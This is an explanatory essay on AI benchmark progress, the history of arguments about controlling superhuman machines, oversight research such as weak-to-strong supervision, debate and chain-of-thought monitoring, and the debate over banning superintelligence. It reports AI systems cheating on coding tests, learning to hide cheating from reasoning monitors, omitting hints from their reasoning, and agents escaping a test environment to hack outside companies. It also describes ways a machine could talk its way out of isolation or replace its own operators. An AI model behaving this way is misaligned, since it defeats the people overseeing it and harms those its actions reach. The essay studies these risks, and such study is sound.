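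Silver and Sutton also criticised training in which people rate a model's answers before anyone has acted on them. A rater who doesn't recognise a good idea will give it a low score, so the model learns to stay within what the rater understands. Silver and Sutton preferred rewards based on the consequences of acting on an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results.

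VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* says the two researchers have a record of accurate predictions but calls their paper conceptual. Their strongest examples come from games and mathematics, where results are relatively easy to check. The main objection is that many other tasks have no reliable score. A user who sleeps longer may be healthier or ill, and a student may get higher marks by memorising likely questions. A system that learns to raise these numbers could score well without helping anyone, much as Fogel's machines scored well by hardly ever predicting a prime.

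Results can also be too slow and too few to learn from. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of 4.9 million games in three days, while a company with a ten-year strategy gets one result after ten years. Even then, the company can't easily separate the strategy's effect from everything else that happened.

Silver and Sutton proposed letting the user state a goal and give feedback, so that the system could learn which measurements matter for that goal. This works best when people can recognise success they couldn't have achieved themselves. For example, a patient can often tell whether the pain has gone without understanding the treatment. The approach works less well when the harm appears later or only a specialist could notice it, which is part of the wider problem of supervising systems more capable than their users.

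### Results against people in late 2026

By September 2026, AI had made its clearest gains where a computer could check the answer. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it was now too easy to distinguish the best systems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

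ARC-AGI-3 gives a less complete picture of superiority. It places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way. The best score in March had been about 0.5%. On the same day as its 62.7% result, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing earlier information. Its score therefore depended heavily on the harness, and the standard score is better for comparing models.

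Open research tasks were harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished AI papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a general success rate, and both models were older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, these agents could evidently write and run experiments but not produce research that the specialists would accept.

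Mathematics is an exception because a computer can sometimes check even original research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check those.

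## Controlling machines more capable than their makers

When no automatic test can check an answer, people may have to judge the answers of a system that understands the subject better than they do. They also have to stop the system in time if something goes wrong. Researchers were already arguing about both tasks in the 1950s, when programs could barely play checkers.

### Turing's forecast on the radio

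Turing raised the problem in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we would "have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), reprints the main passage.

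This was a forecast, not a goal, and it leaves out a step, because greater intelligence doesn't by itself put anyone in charge. A chess program can beat the world champion without gaining any power over the tournament. Machines would take control only if people handed over decisions or the machines found a way to seize them.

In another radio talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. He thought that people would still feel greatly humbled. He didn't discuss how they would recognise those moments.

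### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Whether people can control machines more capable than themselves was a central question for Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore correct it whenever they like. His best evidence was IBM's checkers programs, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that such machines were no longer under the programmer's "completely effective control".

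Wiener's argument about speed applies even to machines that are no more intelligent than people. Even if we can understand everything such a machine does, we may do so only after it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the body sends no information about its position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch can't control the machine without knowing when to turn it off.

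Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions a second and its operator needs five seconds to notice a fault and stop it. The machine will take another 5,000 actions before it is stopped. Its owners could make it wait for approval before any irreversible action, but it would lose most of its speed. If one action in 1,000 needs approval and each approval takes 30 seconds, work that took one second would take 31.

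Wiener also argued that a machine could carry out its instructions perfectly and still ruin its owner. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt the company with unsaleable bottles before anyone realised production should have stopped six months earlier. He had made the same general point in an unpublished 1949 essay for the New York Times, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

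In his more serious military example, armed forces couldn't train a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough experience, so they would have to use war games. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won a "nominal victory on points" and destroyed the country.

A badly chosen purpose is more dangerous in a fast machine, because people have less time to correct it. Speed matters less when the purpose is right, since the machine then needs little correction. Wiener therefore warned that when people can't intervene, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

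He also compared the problem to slavery. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This is less convincing than his other arguments, because a slave has wishes that did not come from his owner, whereas a machine's builders have at least some influence over what it pursues.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of the reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines.

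Samuel was right that computers don't work by magic, but Wiener's factory could go bankrupt just by following its instructions, even without a will of its own. Good made a related point in 1962 when he noted that homing missiles behave as if motivated, whether or not they feel anything.

The phrase "nothing comes out" can mean that a program's output depends on its instructions and data, which is true, or that the programmer can predict the output, which may be false. The coefficients that Samuel's checkers program learned fit his own notion of subsidiary intentions, and a person can be responsible for such intentions without having foreseen them.

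According to Good, the saying that computers do only what people program them to do was beginning "to wear thin". He gave the example of a program that proved that a triangle with two equal sides has equal base angles. The program compared the triangle with its mirror image. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good said that some machine proofs were better than those their programmers would have thought of.

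Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people didn't trouble everyone either. Newell and Simon considered a person no more or less determinate than a computer, according to Burck's Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). They could reject magic and still expect machines to do whatever a human brain does.

Samuel told Fortune that machines would one day program other machines and design more powerful ones, but only after people had shown them how. He thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have, so people would remain superior. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

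Burck supported this by estimating that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. The article's figures don't support that total. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the estimate. Cost was therefore a much weaker safeguard than Fortune's readers would have thought.

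The article also describes a warning by the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler that military computers would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck replied that Johnson and Kobler assumed people would take the worst possible course, and that a company which left its judgement to machines would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. The second point depends on how good the machines are, because if they are usually right, a company that waits for a person to check them is at a disadvantage.

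Samuel didn't change his mind. In drafts of a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". He also wrote that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because Wiener thought computers would always be far less complex than brains, and that the gap had since narrowed greatly. If Wiener's confidence rested on that gap, its narrowing was a reason for more concern, and one draft says Wiener would have seen it that way.

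Wiener's points about speed and badly chosen purposes still hold after his exchange with Samuel, because neither requires a machine with a will. Samuel's point about responsibility also holds, since the people who choose a machine's purpose can't blame the machine for pursuing it. But his claim that the makers must understand more than the machine has not held up, since AlphaGo Zero found moves that none of its developers could have taught it.

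### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might help people control it, and in 1965 he welcomed such a machine on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The condition is circular because we have to ask the machine how to control it and trust the answer. If the machine answers honestly and helpfully, it is already under control in the way that matters most. Otherwise, it might recommend a method that it knows will fail.

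We can't tell from the advice alone whether the machine is docile. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that its advice would look equally good either way. After hearing the advice, we should still put the chance at 90%. Now suppose we have a test that catches bad advice 80% of the time and never rejects good advice. If the advice passes, the chance that the machine is docile rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%. Good's proposal can therefore work to the extent that people can check the answer without relying on the machine.

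He made a similar suggestion about ethics in 1982, in a passage that lukeprog reprints. He wrote that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years, so one approach to designing an ethical machine might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them. Its answers would be harder to check than advice about control, because engineers can at least test a shutdown mechanism, while philosophers disagree about what would count as a correct theory of ethics.

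In 1962 Good had been more worried about machines fighting one another. He wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a "summit conference", perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government.

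If two countries' machines decide to merge, neither government has made the decision. Each government would also have built its machine to serve its own country, so at least one machine would probably have to give up part of its purpose. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a union of American and Soviet defence computers begins a machine dictatorship.

A single machine would prevent wars between machines, but it would also leave people without a second, independent source of advice. They could not compare two machines' answers and investigate the differences, so they would have to find the machine's mistakes by themselves. Placing it under the United Nations would settle who has legal authority over it, but officials might not be able to tell when to overrule it.

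### Minsky and the off switch

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a September 1966 article for Scientific American, Minsky accepted that a reader might doubt whether machines would ever be intelligent. But he considered it unreasonable to think that they could "become nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop", or that people would always be able to compete with them. He left open whether people could keep some control, but said that the presence of intellectually superior beings would change human aspirations either way.

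Life magazine attributed much stronger statements to Minsky in 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach quotes him as predicting that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years and reach genius level a few months later. Darrach also quotes him as saying that once computers got control, we might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

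Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. The article contains other careless errors, such as giving Turing's first name as Ronald and misspelling the name of the robot Shakey. The date attributed to Minsky also fits badly with his earlier statements. In 1964 he told Fortune that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, and in 1966 he wrote that it was hard to say how close the crucial step was. The concern about control is more consistent with his own writing, but the Life quotations are poor evidence of his exact views.

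Darrach's article asks why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous machine, and reports the answer that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences would be like "cutting off its food supply". A rival country might also take advantage of the shutdown. The switch would still work, but using it could be worse than leaving the machine on. People could avoid this by keeping a slower system ready to take over, if they were willing to pay for it and practise using it.

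In 1970 Good described how a machine could make the switch useless without touching it. According to the passage in lukeprog, the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Every step might look like sensible management. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

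Isolating the machine has a similar weakness. Vinge argued in 1993 that a machine thinking a million times faster than its guards could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would set it free. In one minute of a guard's time, such a machine would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan its next sentence. Guards could refuse all advice, but then they would have little reason to keep the machine. Cade, whom lukeprog also quotes, described the same trade-off for governments in 1966: restricting a machine's information would make its advice worse, but giving it everything would amount to surrendering the nation to its judgement.

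### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park and later led AI research in Edinburgh, worried that people might lose control in a more ordinary way, by depending on programs whose reasoning they couldn't follow. In the early 1980s he argued that programs people depend on should stay within a "human window", meaning that a person could follow each step given the limits of human memory and calculating speed.

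A program can miss the window by storing too much or by calculating too much, and both can happen in chess endgames. With a king and queen against a king and rook, there are 64 × 63 × 62 × 61, or about 15.2 million, ways to place the four pieces on different squares. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work backwards from the finished positions and store the result of every legal position. The program then played perfectly by looking up the answers. A person memorising one placement a second for eight hours a day would need about 530 days to learn them all. A program that instead searched millions of continuations before each move would need little memory, but nobody could repeat its calculation.

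In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Thompson's database. Perfect play wins in at most 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move. The database's defence was correct but differed from the one in chess books, and the database contained no explanations he could have learned from.

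The ending with a king and rook against a lone king shows what Michie preferred. Ivan Bratko, who worked with him, wrote a short list of goals for it. The program looks for a quick checkmate. If there is none, it reduces the area open to the enemy king. If it can't do that, it brings its own king closer. It always keeps the rook safe. Following this list may take longer than perfect play, which forces mate in at most 16 moves, but the rules of chess allow 50, so the delay doesn't matter. A person can check every move against the list.

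Some problems may have no solution based on human concepts. Chess experts believed that two bishops couldn't generally beat a knight until Thompson's endgame database showed in 1983 that they can, sometimes only after 66 accurate moves. People who studied the database struggled to turn its play into a method. A program confined to human concepts would probably have missed many of those wins.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how well people use the explanations. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time but nobody can follow its reasoning, while another is right 97% of the time and explains its answers. If operators never overrule the second system when it is right, they must catch two-thirds of its errors to match the first. Catching 80% would raise accuracy to 99.4%. Michie was thinking of systems such as nuclear power stations and air defences, where one uncaught error can do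 so much harm that average accuracy is the wrong measure.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Michie's approach limits the machine to what its supervisors can understand. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI later tested whether a supervisor could improve a stronger system without understanding it. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a larger one stood in for the superhuman machine.

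Researchers first trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and this copy the student recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

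When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct labels. A student that only copied its supervisor would have recovered none of it. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers where the labels disagreed. GPT-4 had learned much of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task it should do.

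The method worked much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This matters because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues also noted that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

The researchers could measure success only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a system more capable than any human wouldn't have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weak supervision can bring out ability a model already has, but it doesn't give supervisors a way to tell whether this has happened.

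In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong methods. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap on the chosen task, and the agents recovered 97%. Some agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train a larger model. The experiment is close to Good's proposal to ask the machine how to control it. Asking was safe here because people had the correct answers and could test the advice themselves.

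### Debate between models

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped that defending a false claim would be harder than exposing it.

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge might not have time to read them all. But if the opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. The method fails if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error, or if the judge doesn't recognise it.

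In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive or evade the other, and gave the models chess-style ratings. They estimated that an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% at finding deliberately hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game.

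These figures come from simplified games, so they don't estimate the chance of controlling a real system. They suggest that the form of supervision matters a lot, and that even debate becomes unreliable when the capability gap is wide. The study also considers supervising in stages, where each model oversees one slightly stronger than itself. Smaller gaps make each stage safer, but the risks add up. If ten stages each have an independent 95% chance of success, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance.

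### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, which might give supervisors something like Michie's window. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. A weaker model caught 95% of the systematic cheating when it read the chain of thought, but 60% when it saw only the actions and the final answer.

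The researchers then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The score had rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, which was not what the researchers intended, and Wiener's bottle factory failed in the same way.

A chain of thought can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. So a supervisor who finds nothing suspicious in the text can't conclude that nothing suspicious affected the answer. However, a hint is easy to use without mentioning it, and a plan with many steps may be too difficult to carry out without writing some of it down.

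*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could shape this text on request, for example by reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. This is encouraging for supervisors, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there. But the test measured obedience to instructions, and Baker's model had learned through training to hide its intentions, without anyone telling it to.

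Developers could also make a model's reasoning unreadable in pursuit of better performance. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several laboratories and universities warned that future models might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, since this could be more efficient than using words. They asked developers to measure how readable a model's reasoning is and consider the result when deciding how to train and deploy it. A laboratory that follows this advice may have to accept a less capable model, as Michie thought the builders of some systems should.

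## Whether superintelligence should be built

Nobody yet has a reliable way to supervise a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, and one response is not to build one. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one. Their opponents want governments to forbid it, at least for now, and some researchers have proposed other kinds of AI that might bring many of the same benefits.

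### What the companies have committed to

In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, linked the company to the beginnings of the field by quoting the Dartmouth conjecture that a machine could simulate every aspect of intelligence. But OpenAI's charter of April 2018 had already set a higher goal than simulation, because its definition of AGI requires machines to outperform people at most economically valuable work. For that reason, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people.

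OpenAI's charter set no limit on how capable its AI could become. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise limits racing, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. By 2025 the company was calling itself "a superintelligence research company" (quoted in VentureBeat). Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

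Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company's "one goal and one product" is a safe superintelligence. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but the plan doesn't specify a final level of capability. The company gives outsiders no way to tell whether safety is ahead.

Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in charge of AI (Fortune, 2025). A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them achieve their own goals. He contrasted this with other companies' aim of automating all valuable work. Like Licklider, he wanted people to set the goals. But Licklider's computer was the junior partner. A superintelligence would be better than its user at everything,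 so the user may be unable to judge how it pursues those goals.

Of the four, only Microsoft described a limit on the machine itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) said the company wanted systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with restrictions on their autonomy. His main example was a medical system that solved 85% of the published case challenges in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital. But he also wanted everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and feel supported. Such a companion isn't domain-specific, so it is unclear how firmly the limit applies.

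### The case for building it

The most appealing argument for building superintelligence is that delay would harm people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. But if a year's delay also lowered the risk of a disaster killing all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, not counting people not yet born. The case for haste therefore holds only if the risk is very small or the extra time would do almost nothing to reduce it.

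The argument also holds only if the cures depend on superintelligence. Suleyman's medical system is a reason to doubt this, since it needs no skill outside medicine. Some problems may be too broad for a specialised system, but the companies have not shown which ones.

Supporters also expect superintelligence to create great wealth. Suleyman mentioned that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hopes AI will raise world economic growth to 10% a year. At that rate the economy would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%. The growth rate doesn't determine who would own the gains.

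In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that superintelligence would contribute most through invention, because a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the number of valuable things it could invent for them. He also thought this would protect jobs, because computing power will always be finite, and using it to replace workers will often be a waste if it can produce valuable inventions instead. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but it fails if computing becomes cheap enough to do both.

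Companies that worry about the dangers usually add that a careful developer should lead. OpenAI wrote in its charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and that it had to be at the cutting edge. Amodei wrote that abstaining could hand AI to authoritarian powers. He wanted Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as ability.

Whether this works depends on how the others react. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 20% to 12.5%. But its entry may make both companies hurry. If that raises their chances of causing a disaster to 30% and 10%, the overall risk returns to 20%, and superintelligence arrives sooner.

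### The case against

Suleyman stated the problem of control about as strongly as any critic. He argued that every company and government with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and said he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could do that. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* and calls such a system inherently uncontrollable, because people could neither understand nor predict it. That is hard to prove, but opponents don't need to prove it, since a developer who can't show that a machine is controllable already has a good reason to wait.

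The people trying to build superintelligence also worry about concentrated power. Altman wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he preferred the second. Zuckerberg proposed giving everyone superintelligence. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

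Meta plans to offer free versions and to sell more computing power by auction, so a rich litigant could still buy a better AI lawyer. Courts also have judges and rules that keep the two sides roughly equal, which many conflicts lack. Someone who releases a pathogen may do great harm before anyone with the same AI can make a vaccine. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there was little precedent for judging this risk, and proposed stricter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments.

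Zuckerberg also described a problem with his own solution. A system working on its own efficiency might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. With just under 1% of the world's computing power, it would then have more intelligence than all other systems combined. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing to people's goals and a smaller share to self-improvement. But if the self-improving system had 10% of the computing power and the others kept their old efficiency, it would still exceed them by about 11 to 1. The remedy works only if the improvements reach the other systems quickly. He said that rivals copy innovations within months, though a machine improving itself might gain a great deal in that time.

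His view of alignment is also too hopeful. He argued that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so by the time billions use them, developers will have aligned them with individuals' interests. But wide use shows only that people trust a product. Users can't check decisions they don't understand, which are the ones that matter most here.

Opponents also complain that nobody asked the public whether superintelligence should be built. OpenAI itself has written that the future should be shaped by people and institutions, "not only by the companies building the most capable systems". Customers' willingness to use a product does not amount to public consent, because the risks also fall on people who never use it.

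### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists are convinced that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories as different as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000 signatories.

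The Statement would not restrict today's chatbots or specialised systems. It would forbid a project that its developer thought safe until other scientists broadly agreed that it was. It sets no threshold for the required scientific consensus or public support, and does not specify who would measure them or in which countries.

In an American poll the institute released with the Statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people who reject the current lack of regulation may still want their country to build it first. The 64% figure is better evidence, although most respondents probably hadn't thought much about the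 subject before.

The signatories don't all want the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio talked about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry, however, thought that superintelligence was by definition something people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition can never be met and the ban is permanent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary. They could all sign the same statement because it leaves open whether to build superintelligence once it is safe.

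### Aguirre's limits and Bengio's Scientist AI

In the March 2025 edition of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has only high intelligence. A chatbot that waits for instructions may have generality and some intelligence but little autonomy. Aguirre thinks people can control systems like these, and he wants developers to build more of them as "Tool AI". Until people know how to govern it, he would forbid any machine that has all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

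He proposes four measures:

- Developers would count and report the computing power they use to train and run AI, by a standard method.
- Governments would set hard caps on both, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Anyone who built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm without anyone having to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection.
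- The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before development, and weaker or narrower ones would face lighter rules.

The three-way test is difficult to apply because autonomy isn't a fixed property of a model. A programmer can take a model that answers questions, ask it repeatedly for the next step towards a goal, and connect its answers to software that carries them out. Aguirre also wants developers to combine tools into larger systems with human oversight. A regulator would therefore have to examine the assembled system, which may exist only on a customer's computers. Strict liability helps because it gives the model's developer a reason to care how customers use it.

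In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed building superhuman AI that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and almost no means of acting on the world. One part would build theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The system could speed up research. It could also act as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

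Suppose the guard allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, would cause serious harm about once every 100 days. The limit therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent takes, and the guard's estimates have to be accurate for events that almost never happen.

People could also turn Bengio's AI scientist back into an agent, as they can with a chatbot, by asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then doing what it recommends. His proposal removes the danger that the machine pursues its own aims, but people could still use it to pursue bad ones, and they would be tempted to let it act directly because that is faster. If the proposal worked, though, it would show that researchers can aim to surpass human understanding without building something that acts by itself.

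### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think superintelligence is a poor basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to develop products from it and users have to change how they work, which is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

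Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People owe most of their power to technology, much as Engelbart argued, and people with AI tools are more capable than people alone. A machine that surpasses an unaided person therefore doesn't automatically surpass an organisation with good tools and the authority to decide what machines may do. They expect much human work to consist of supervising AI, using ordinary methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

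"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies might help if superintelligence is near, but would otherwise concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find and fix weaknesses. It favours measures that are useful in either case, such as better defences against cyberattacks and rules that protect people who report problems.

Rapid progress on tests doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since their forecast is mostly about the slow steps after invention. Events inside AI companies are a bigger problem for their view. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This didn't require any customer to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a badly secured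 test is an ordinary failure with ordinary remedies. That is plausible for these agents, but it assumes that the people applying the remedies stay ahead of the agents.

Their preferred measures conflict with a ban on superintelligence less than the argument suggests. A government can strengthen its hospitals' computers and also forbid projects to build superintelligence. The sharpest conflict is over whether the ban would require so much control over computing that it would create the concentrated power they fear.

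### Could anyone enforce a stop at human level?

A ban needs a definition that a court could apply. Hardin's announcement of the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system that narrowly beat everyone at 600 tasks out of 1,000 would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

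However, lawmakers can set a limit without a natural boundary, just as countries set an age of adulthood even though people mature gradually. A government could set the limit somewhat below the level it feared and accept that this would ban some harmless systems. It would also have to limit how fast systems run and how many copies run at once, because a thousand fast copies of a human-level researcher can do far more than any person. Aguirre's proposal would address this by capping the running of AI as well as its training.

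Checking whether a system is superintelligent is harder. By the time a trained system can be tested, it already exists and could be stolen. The result can also depend on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. A panel could make the final judgment. As a precedent, Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence* describes an agreement that requires independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. But OpenAI would want those experts to agree with its claim, while a company facing a ban would want the panel to find that its system fell short, and would have little reason to show the system at its best.

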